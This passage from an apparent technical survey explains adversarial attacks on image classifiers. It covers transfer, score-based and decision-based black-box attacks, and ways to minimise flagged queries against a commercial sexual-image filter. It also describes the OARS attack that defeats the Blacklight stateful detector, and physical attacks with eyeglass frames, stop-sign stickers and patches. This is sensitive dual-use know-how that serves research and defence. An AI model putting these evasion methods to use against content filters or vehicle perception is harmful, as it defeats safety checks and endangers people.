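In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had also shifted robust features slightly towards the new labels. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features and trained on the random-target set scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such leakage. On the fixed-order set, the same method scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh accepted the original result on that set as better supported.

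*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In this view, the labels leak information about the first network, which the second partly copies.

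In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain nothing useful to learn. The method pushes one network towards the wrong class while pushing ten others towards the right one. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Networks trained on these images, with labels in the fixed order, reached 2.5% accuracy on the real test set. Under the same conditions, networks trained on images made with ordinary projected gradient descent reached 23.7%.

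Nakkiran also produced the weakness from data with no faint patterns. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to each pixel value. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

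In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that fixing bugs won't be enough, because some attacks use patterns that really predict the label. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They told Wallace that copying useful features from one network to another is exactly what they had proposed. Nakkiran's images support them here. The labels on those images also match the first network's answers, yet the new network learned almost nothing useful from them, so matching labels alone can't explain the transfer of accuracy.

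It is less clear how useful the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) repeated the procedure with other kinds of learning. According to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the patterns work in supervised learning but do poorly in self-supervised learning (which uses no labels) and when a network must transfer to a new task. That makes them look more like shortcuts for one task than general knowledge about images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabelling test to five sets of medical images and finds the patterns there too, so they are not limited to photographs. They can also do harm without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference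 to non-robust features.

### Features that share space inside a network

A network layer represents each feature as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement, called *superposition*, works because few features are active at once.

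Suppose 30 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and the network filters out any "dog" signal below 0.5. A photograph that fully activates three of them produces a signal of 0.3, which is below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 30 at a strength of 0.3 produces a signal of 30 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the network detects a dog. The change looks like noise because the 30 features have nothing to do with dogs.

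Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks, varying how often features were active in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Adversarial training lowered both, and networks trained without it had about twice as much average interference between features.

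Vulnerability didn't match the amount of superposition exactly. It dropped sharply when the features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would suggest. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

For ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a few features at a time, and took a good reconstruction as a sign of little superposition. More robust versions of ResNet18 gave better reconstructions, which is consistent with robustness reducing superposition but doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary version vulnerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026),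 a survey, also treats the evidence from deep networks as less direct than that from toy models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### How the changes affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures to make ten networks choose the wrong class. They changed each pixel by at most 32 brightness steps, which people could notice but which would not make them mistake the animal if they had time to look. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down.

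People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the control. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures of neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and people chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image. The altered images had a much larger effect on networks, with a 57% to 89% success rate at fooling two that were not used to create them.

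Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different class, and chose which looked more like one of those classes. For instance, they might be asked which looked more like a cat, even if both showed an omelette. With a budget of two steps, people chose the version altered towards the named class on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that had not been used to make the images chose that version on 85.3%. Over all budgets, people chose it 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

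The definition of an adversarial example still holds after these results, because people shown a single altered picture made few errors, even at 16 steps. But an image that looks ordinary to people can still contain a signal that affects them slightly. Forcing them to choose between near-identical pictures makes that signal measurable, but their choices are weak evidence of how they would judge the same picture in daily life.

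Other experiments on people used more conspicuous images, including patterns like television static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. That weakens the case that human and machine vision are broadly similar, but the criticism doesn't directly apply to the 2023 experiments, which compared two versions of the same photograph.

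### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. In the cat and dog example, the faint pattern explains why training produces the weights, and the accumulation of small linear effects explains how the attacker reverses the sum. Superposition can add to the same weakness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features because they interfere heavily with other features and raise the loss when an attacker flips them. Geometry may also limit how robust any classifier can be, whatever it has learned.

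Yet no single cause is necessary. The cat and dog classifier computes only one feature, so it has no superposition, but it is still easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks become more vulnerable through superposition alone, and with Nakkiran's black and white images, the weakness comes from memorised errors. Nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes in a large network trained on real photographs.

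The transfer of attacks between networks can't show whether faint patterns in the data or superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, because shared patterns and similar arrangements of features both predict it. A better test would reduce superposition in a real network without changing its training data. If the network became robust while still using the faint patterns, superposition would be the main cause. If it stayed vulnerable, that would point to the patterns instead. Gorton and Lewis had no method for running this test.

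Another test could use human subjects. Veerabadran and colleagues computed their perturbations against several networks at once, which favours patterns the networks share, while Nakkiran's method finds changes that fool only one network. If people's small bias comes from real patterns in images, it should disappear when they see perturbations made with Nakkiran's method.

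## Attacking a model that can only be queried

The image attacks described so far need the network's gradient, which the operator of an online service keeps private. A user submits an input and gets back a label, sometimes with confidence scores. An attacker can instead develop the attack on a substitute network or estimate the gradient from the service's outputs.

### Attacking a stand-in

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains or downloads a *surrogate model* to stand in for the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the surrogate with any white-box method and submits them to the target. *Transfer* means that an example made for one model also fools another.

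An attacker with suitable training data can build a surrogate without contacting the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed how an attacker with little data can build one by querying the target. They started with as few as 100 images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then used the surrogate's gradient to alter a copy of each image in a direction that changed its output quickly, and sent the copies to the target for labels. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. Random noise did not work in place of the altered copies.

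The researchers' main target was a classifier for handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them on MNIST without showing them the network. One surrogate, which began with 150 MNIST images, was only 81% accurate, against 95% for the target, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. Another, which began with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, and 78.72% of its examples fooled the target. Apparently, a surrogate's accuracy matters less than having its decision boundaries in roughly the right places.

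*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that a version of the method that needed fewer queries produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, using 800 queries. These early attacks succeeded under easy conditions. The MetaMind attack, for instance, could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range.

Transfer works less well on harder tasks, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested the surrogate method on CIFAR-10 and reached the chosen class in 5.3% of attempts with a Carlini and Wagner attack and 11.5% with the fast gradient sign method. The Carlini and Wagner attack used a high value of the constant κ to make the surrogate's errors more confident, since confident errors are more likely to transfer. *ZOO*'s own attack, which queried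 the target directly, succeeded 96.8% of the time.

### Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

A *score-based attack* uses the confidences the target returns. Suppose the toy spam filter reports its probability of spam. The prize offer gets 0.982, and adding one "thesis" lowers this to 0.924. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) converts these probabilities back into scores of 4.0 and 2.5, so the attacker learns that "thesis" has a weight of −1.5. Four queries, one for the original and one for each word, reveal all three weights.

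For a network, the attacker can raise and lower one brightness value slightly and compare the results:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here f is a loss computed from the returned confidences, eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is a small number. This *finite-difference* estimate takes two queries per value. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so estimating one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack such as projected gradient descent needs many gradients. A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one run of backpropagation.

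Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by updating 128 values at a time instead of waiting for a full gradient. They also searched for a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the photograph, which left only 3,072 values to choose. A full gradient over those values takes 6,144 queries. With at most 384,000 queries per image, the attack made Inception v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs. The noise had an average L2 norm of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack.

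A smaller search space may not contain an adversarial example. For a photograph of a bagel, a search over noise images of 32 by 32 pixels found nothing that caused any misclassification. The researchers then enlarged the noise image to 64 and later 128 pixels a side, and eventually got the label "grand piano" after a total of about 3.9 million queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once, in random directions u₁ to uₙ:

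$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P(t \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

P is the target's confidence in the class t that the attacker wants, and σ sets the size of the trial changes. If moving along uᵢ raises that confidence, the estimate shifts towards uᵢ, and otherwise away from it. Each estimate used 50 altered copies, one for each of 25 random directions and their opposites. Among 268,203 dimensions, 25 random directions capture about 1% of the gradient's length (the square root of 25/268,203). Among 3,072 dimensions they would capture about 9%, so the number of dimensions still matters. But an attack can work with poor estimates because their errors point in different directions at each step and largely cancel, while the small correct part accumulates.

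The researchers fed these estimates into projected gradient descent and attacked Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, aiming at a random wrong class each time:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns only its top class, the attacker has to start with a photograph of the wrong class, because otherwise that class would never appear in the output. The attack gradually changes this photograph to resemble the original while keeping the wrong class on top. In a single demonstration, with the perturbation limited to ε = 0.1, a version of this attack made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

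In the table, hiding the confidences raises the number of queries from 11,550 to 2.7 million. Clarifai, another image-recognition service, charged about $2.40 per 1,000 predictions in 2018, so the attacker's bill at that price would have risen from $28 to about $6,500. To replace the missing confidence, Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and used the share that received the desired label. This multiplied the number of queries by about 50 and accounts for most of the increase. Attacks designed to use only labels need far fewer queries.

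### Walking along the decision boundary

A *decision-based attack* uses only the final label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first one that worked on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise, or a photograph of the desired class if the attack is targeted. It then repeats these steps:

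1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the label is wrong even then. Otherwise go back and try another direction.

The attack moves a misclassified image along the decision boundary, bringing it close to the original. The boundary is nearly flat at close range, so about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the median squared change was less than half that of the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack, although DeepFool found even smaller changes. The drawback was that reliably finding small perturbations took over 100,000 queries, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

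The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step, though a failure also shows where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both outcomes to estimate the gradient's direction at a point x on the boundary:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

The u_b are random directions, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right again. In a two-pixel image where the true gradient is (2, 1), suppose brightening either pixel keeps the label wrong and darkening either one restores the right label. Multiplying each of these four directions by its φ and averaging the results gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees from the true direction. HopSkipJump steps along its estimated gradient, away from the boundary, then returns to the boundary by a binary search on the line to the original image, and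 repeats.

Other attacks search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. OPT uses a binary search to measure the distance to the boundary along each of many random directions. Sign-OPT uses fewer queries by checking only whether each new direction is better than the current one. RayS, made for the L-infinity norm, changes every value by the same amount and searches only over which values go up and which go down, reversing the direction of change for whole rectangles of the image at a time.

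Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and counted any wrong class as a success. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median perturbation down to a set size. The last column gives the number of queries that still got the original label.

| Attack | Perturbation reached | All queries | Still given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 norm of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
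| Boundary Attack | L2 norm of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 norm of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 norm of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity norm of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity norm of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

An L2 norm of 10 is a generous limit, equivalent to changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by between six and seven brightness steps. This is why the Boundary Attack needs thousands of queries here rather than 100,000. The comparison with the 2.7 million queries of 2018 also makes the newer attacks look better than they should, because that figure was for reaching a chosen class, which is harder. Still, hiding the confidence scores clearly protects a model much less than it once did.

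Recent work still uses only labels but tries to search more efficiently. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that this is hard because the label changes only near the boundary, so queries elsewhere give the attacker little information. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines such a search with hints from surrogate models. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes methods that take the idea of a smaller search space further than enlarged noise does. They compress an image into a short list of numbers with one network, search over that list, and turn the result back into an image with another network. *GuidedRay* (2026) needs no surrogate for targeted attacks, only one or more images that the target model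 already assigns to the desired class.

### When a query can cost an account

Researchers usually rank these attacks by the total number of queries. That makes sense if every query has the same price. A filter for forbidden images is different, because a harmless upload costs the user almost nothing, while several blocked ones can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count *flagged* queries, those that the filter classifies as bad, separately:

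$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In the ImageNet test, the original class counts as the forbidden one, so the last column of the table gives the number of flagged queries, which is at least half the total for every attack. Score-based attacks would do worse, since they usually start from the forbidden image and nearly all their queries are flagged. A transfer attack with a ready-made surrogate needs no probing queries, but training a surrogate on the target's answers requires some flagged ones.

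Existing attacks rank in the same order when only flagged queries are counted, but the ranking changes once the attacks are redesigned to avoid flags. Suppose an attack has to locate the boundary between an accepted image and a forbidden one to within a thousandth of the distance between them. A binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 get flagged. An attacker can instead start at the accepted image and move towards the forbidden one a thousandth of the distance at a time, stopping at the first flag. This *line search* may take 1,000 queries, but only one gets flagged. A compromise is to take coarse steps until the first flag, then go back one step and take fine steps until the second, which requires at most about 63 queries.

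This trick helps OPT most, because OPT spends nearly all its queries measuring distances. With line searches, OPT needs 686 flagged queries instead of 4,975. That is fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, even though OPT is the least efficient attack by total queries. HopSkipJump's queries mostly test which side of the boundary a point is on, and about half of those are flagged however the attacker arranges them. Replacing HopSkipJump's gradient estimate with OPT's produced the best L2 attack, with about 610 flagged queries.

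However, this hybrid needs about 1.1 million harmless queries, compared with roughly 800 for the original HopSkipJump. By the cost formula, the hybrid is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be cheaper. The case for a modified RayS is much clearer, because one version needs fewer flagged queries than the original RayS and slightly fewer harmless ones.

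The researchers also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had marked as sexual. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255, which is visible. The modified attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the modified attack would need about 12 accounts per image instead of 25. These account numbers are estimates, because the detector itself imposed no such penalty.

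### Rate limits and detectors that remember queries

A limit on queries per minute stops only attacks that need many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, an attack that needs 2.7 million queries takes 25 hours, but HopSkipJump, which needs 1,752, takes less than a minute.

An operator can also make the answers less consistent. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) train many small classifiers on different features and let a random few answer each query. An input near the boundary may then get different labels on different tries, which disrupts a binary search. An attacker can repeat a query and take the majority answer, but this takes more queries, which is the purpose of the design. Their experiments used synthetic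 data, so the benefit for a real filter is uncertain.

A *stateful* defence tries to detect an attack in progress. Most query-based attacks send long series of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing a compact description of each account's queries and checking whether new queries resemble earlier ones too closely. An attacker can get around this by spreading the queries over many accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also devised the first attack on their own defence, *query blinding*, in which the attacker transforms each query so that it looks different but still gets a useful answer.

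*Blacklight* (2020) handles attackers with multiple accounts by comparing each query with those of all users. It rounds the pixel values, turns overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes, and keeps 50 codes per image. Small changes to an image leave most of its codes unchanged. If a new image shares more than about half of its codes with an earlier one, the service refuses to classify it. In tests in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023), six standard attacks all had a 0% success rate against it. Blinding the queries with small rotations and shifts helped only occasionally, because it also degrades the precise answers that an attack needs.

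The refusals show the attacker which queries count as too similar. Feng and colleagues used this to build an adaptive attack, OARS. It uses early refusals to estimate how far apart queries must be, then adjusts an existing attack to keep that distance, replacing any query that the service still rejects. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the success rate of the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. SurFree, a decision-based attack, reached 93% with 1,006, while the Boundary Attack reached only 38%. For each of the four stateful defences they tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded almost every time. They estimated the added cost of the queries at $1 to $18 at the prices of commercial services.

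The work on OARS does not establish what would happen if refusals also counted against an account. Debenedetti and colleagues leave stateful detection out of their cost measure, and the methods for avoiding flags and for evading stateful detection conflict. A line search avoids flags by sending hundreds of almost identical pictures, which is the pattern that Blacklight detects, while OARS has to provoke refusals to learn from them. An operator who suspended accounts for both flags and refusals would probably make an attack much more expensive.

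Such strictness would also affect honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a similarity-based detector can mistake a series of security-camera stills for an attack. The paper also reports getting past Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack. A looser threshold avoids flagging the camera's owner but lets an attacker take smaller steps. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), a defender can measure this trade-off reliably only against an attacker who adapts to the defence, so Blacklight's original score of 0% was of little use in choosing a threshold.

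## Making the attack survive in a physical object or a working file

An uploaded picture reaches an image classifier almost exactly as the attacker left it. But a car photographs a stop sign with its own camera, so an attacker can change only the sign. Similarly, a malware detector computes its features from a file, so an attacker has to change the file. Researchers call the numbers a model takes as input the *feature space*, and the signs, files and messages those numbers come from the *problem space*.

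In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues write the step from an object z to its features x as a function, x = φ(z). An attacker who has worked out a better x still needs an object that produces it, which is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. The toy spam filter's three word counts are easy to produce, because anyone can write a message with "free" twice, "winner" once and "thesis" three times. But if the operator adds a fourth feature, the total number of words, a gradient step could lead to feature values for a five-word message containing those six words, and no such message exists. Adding "thesis" three times also makes the message three words longer, whether or not that helps the spammer. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products *side-effect features*.

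"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets out four constraints on any attack that has to produce a real object. *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding words to an email or stickers to a sign. *Preserved semantics* means the object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the paper requires only that both versions pass the same tests. *Plausibility* means a person inspecting the object would notice nothing odd, which is hard to check without human judges. *Robustness to preprocessing* means the change survives whatever happens to the input before the model reads it, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

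### From a file to a sheet of paper

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the researchers printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a phone, roughly straight on and in normal indoor light, then gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with a budget of 16/255, on 102 random photographs per attack.

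| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that almost always worked on digital files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. The researchers attribute this to its repeated steps, which produce subtler changes that a printer and camera destroy more easily.

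Another test used only photographs whose attacked files had already fooled the classifier, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label. This selection helped the one-step attack but made the repeated attacks less durable. Printing and photographing undid 87.5% of the errors from the least-likely-class attack, compared with 72.2% for randomly chosen photographs. For repeated attacks, a confident error on a file is therefore poor evidence that the error will survive printing and photographing.

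### Optimising over many views

An attack survives more easily when a phone is pointed straight at a page. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that changing the distance between the camera and the object severely disrupted most attacks.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded to this problem by including the variation in the optimisation. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, searches for one altered object that gets the wrong answer on average over random views:

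$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

T is a range of transformations, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise, and t is one of them drawn at random. P is the classifier's probability for y*, the class the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after t is applied, and λ sets the weight given to this difference.

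Suppose one change to an object's surface raises log P by 6 from the front but lowers it by 4 from the side, while another change of the same size raises it by 2 from both. An attack computed on a frontal photograph would use the first change. Expectation over transformation would use the second, because it raises log P by an average of 2 over the two views, compared with 1 for the first.

Because no attacker can compute the average over every possible view, the method draws a few random views at each step, averages their gradients and adjusts the object slightly. For a solid object, t renders the object by wrapping the pattern x' around a three-dimensional model and drawing it from a random angle. Each pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of points in the pattern, plus a constant, so the attacker can trace the gradient back to the pattern.

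Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, with full access to the network. They altered 1,000 images and tried each under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though some scored much lower. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern aimed at "rifle" and a baseball with one aimed at "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints.

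| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. However, making the attack work from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes it look less plausible.

### Glasses, road signs and patches

Sharif (2019), in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, found that invisible changes are impractical on a real face. A digital attack that could alter the whole face needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 brightness steps on average. Printing and scanning such a change introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would obscure it.

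Sharif therefore put the change on printed eyeglass frames, which cover about 6% of the face image but can have any colours the printer can produce. To impersonate person t, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\, t) + \kappa_1\, \mathrm{TV}(r) + \kappa_2\, \mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

where r is the pattern on the frames and X is a set of photographs of the wearer, so that the pattern works for more than one pose. TV is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, since a camera may not capture such differences accurately. NPS, the *non-printability score*, is large when the pattern contains colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ balance the three terms.

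Three people wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. Sharif had full access to the two networks, one of which recognised 10 people and the other 143. In five of six tests, wearers avoided recognition in at least 97% of images. In the sixth, the frames never worked, but a larger pair covering 10% of the image succeeded 80% of the time. The wearer in that test was the only person in the smaller network's training data who wore glasses, so Sharif suspected that the network associated glasses with him.

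Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. Operators often accept a match only above a certain probability. With such a threshold, the success rates of the two weakest attempts fell from about 16% to zero, while two others stayed at 100%.

Sharif also attacked Face++, a commercial service, by digitally adding eyeglass frames to photographs. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but Sharif did not test them with printed frames. The missing test matters because the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes flat accessories as less effective against commercial systems and open to detection by anti-spoofing defences.

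Road signs are harder to attack than faces in a controlled room because a car sees them from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, averaged the loss over both real photographs of a sign and simulated variations, since simulation alone might miss physical effects. They restricted their alterations to patches on the sign's surface so that the result looked like graffiti.

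Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier they had built chose "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. When the researchers filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded on 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second classifier, a similar set of stickers succeeded 80% of the time from fixed positions and 87.5% of the time from the car.

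These rates were measured under favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues knew both classifiers' weights and cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used to compute the attack. With partly random crops, the classifiers chose the target class 70% and 60% of the time, although they still misclassified the stop sign in at least 90% of cases. A real car also needs an *object detector*, which must find the sign in the scene before identifying it.

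A printed *patch* doesn't have to alter any particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed an image that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P\big(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big]$$

The function A applies a random rotation or change of size t to the patch p, then pastes it into photograph x at location l. This is expectation over transformation that also averages over backgrounds and positions. The patch's pixels can take any value, so its area is the perturbation budget.

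In one demonstration, VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted into test photographs as a control, was much less effective than the computed patches. Brown and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet classifier has to label the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. VGG16 was one of the networks used to compute the patch. On a phone app that the researchers had not used to compute it, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

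### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks for hiding signs, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers computed the stickers on two surrogate models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away.

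Only one of the cars recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. Two succeeded every time and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, and one used the attack of Eykholt and colleagues.

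Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is a feature they call *spatial memorisation*. Once a car with this feature detects a sign, it keeps the result until it passes the sign's location. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars tested still reacted as though the sign were there.

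This makes hiding a sign much harder. Stickers that fool the detector in most frames still fail if the car recognises the sign for a moment. A fake sign, on the other hand, has to fool the car only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

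If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 3% of the time, and a fake sign, which must succeed in at least one, works 97% of the time. The older studies averaged over frames and would have reported 50% for both.

The researchers applied these formulas to attacks on research models whose weights the attacker knew. Their reproduction of Eykholt and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame but only 6.6% by the new measure. It worked in almost every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Another of the three attacks had a rate of 87.1% per frame and 45.1% by the new measure. The study that introduced this attack also included a fake-sign attack, which scored 87.6% by the new measure on a known model and 64.2% on other models. Fake signs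 may therefore be the more serious threat, although Wang and colleagues did not try them on the cars.

Spatial memorisation can't fully explain the failures, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates probably accounts for much of the difference. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, but a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres will often fool it at 18, so the formulas may understate the success of hiding attacks.

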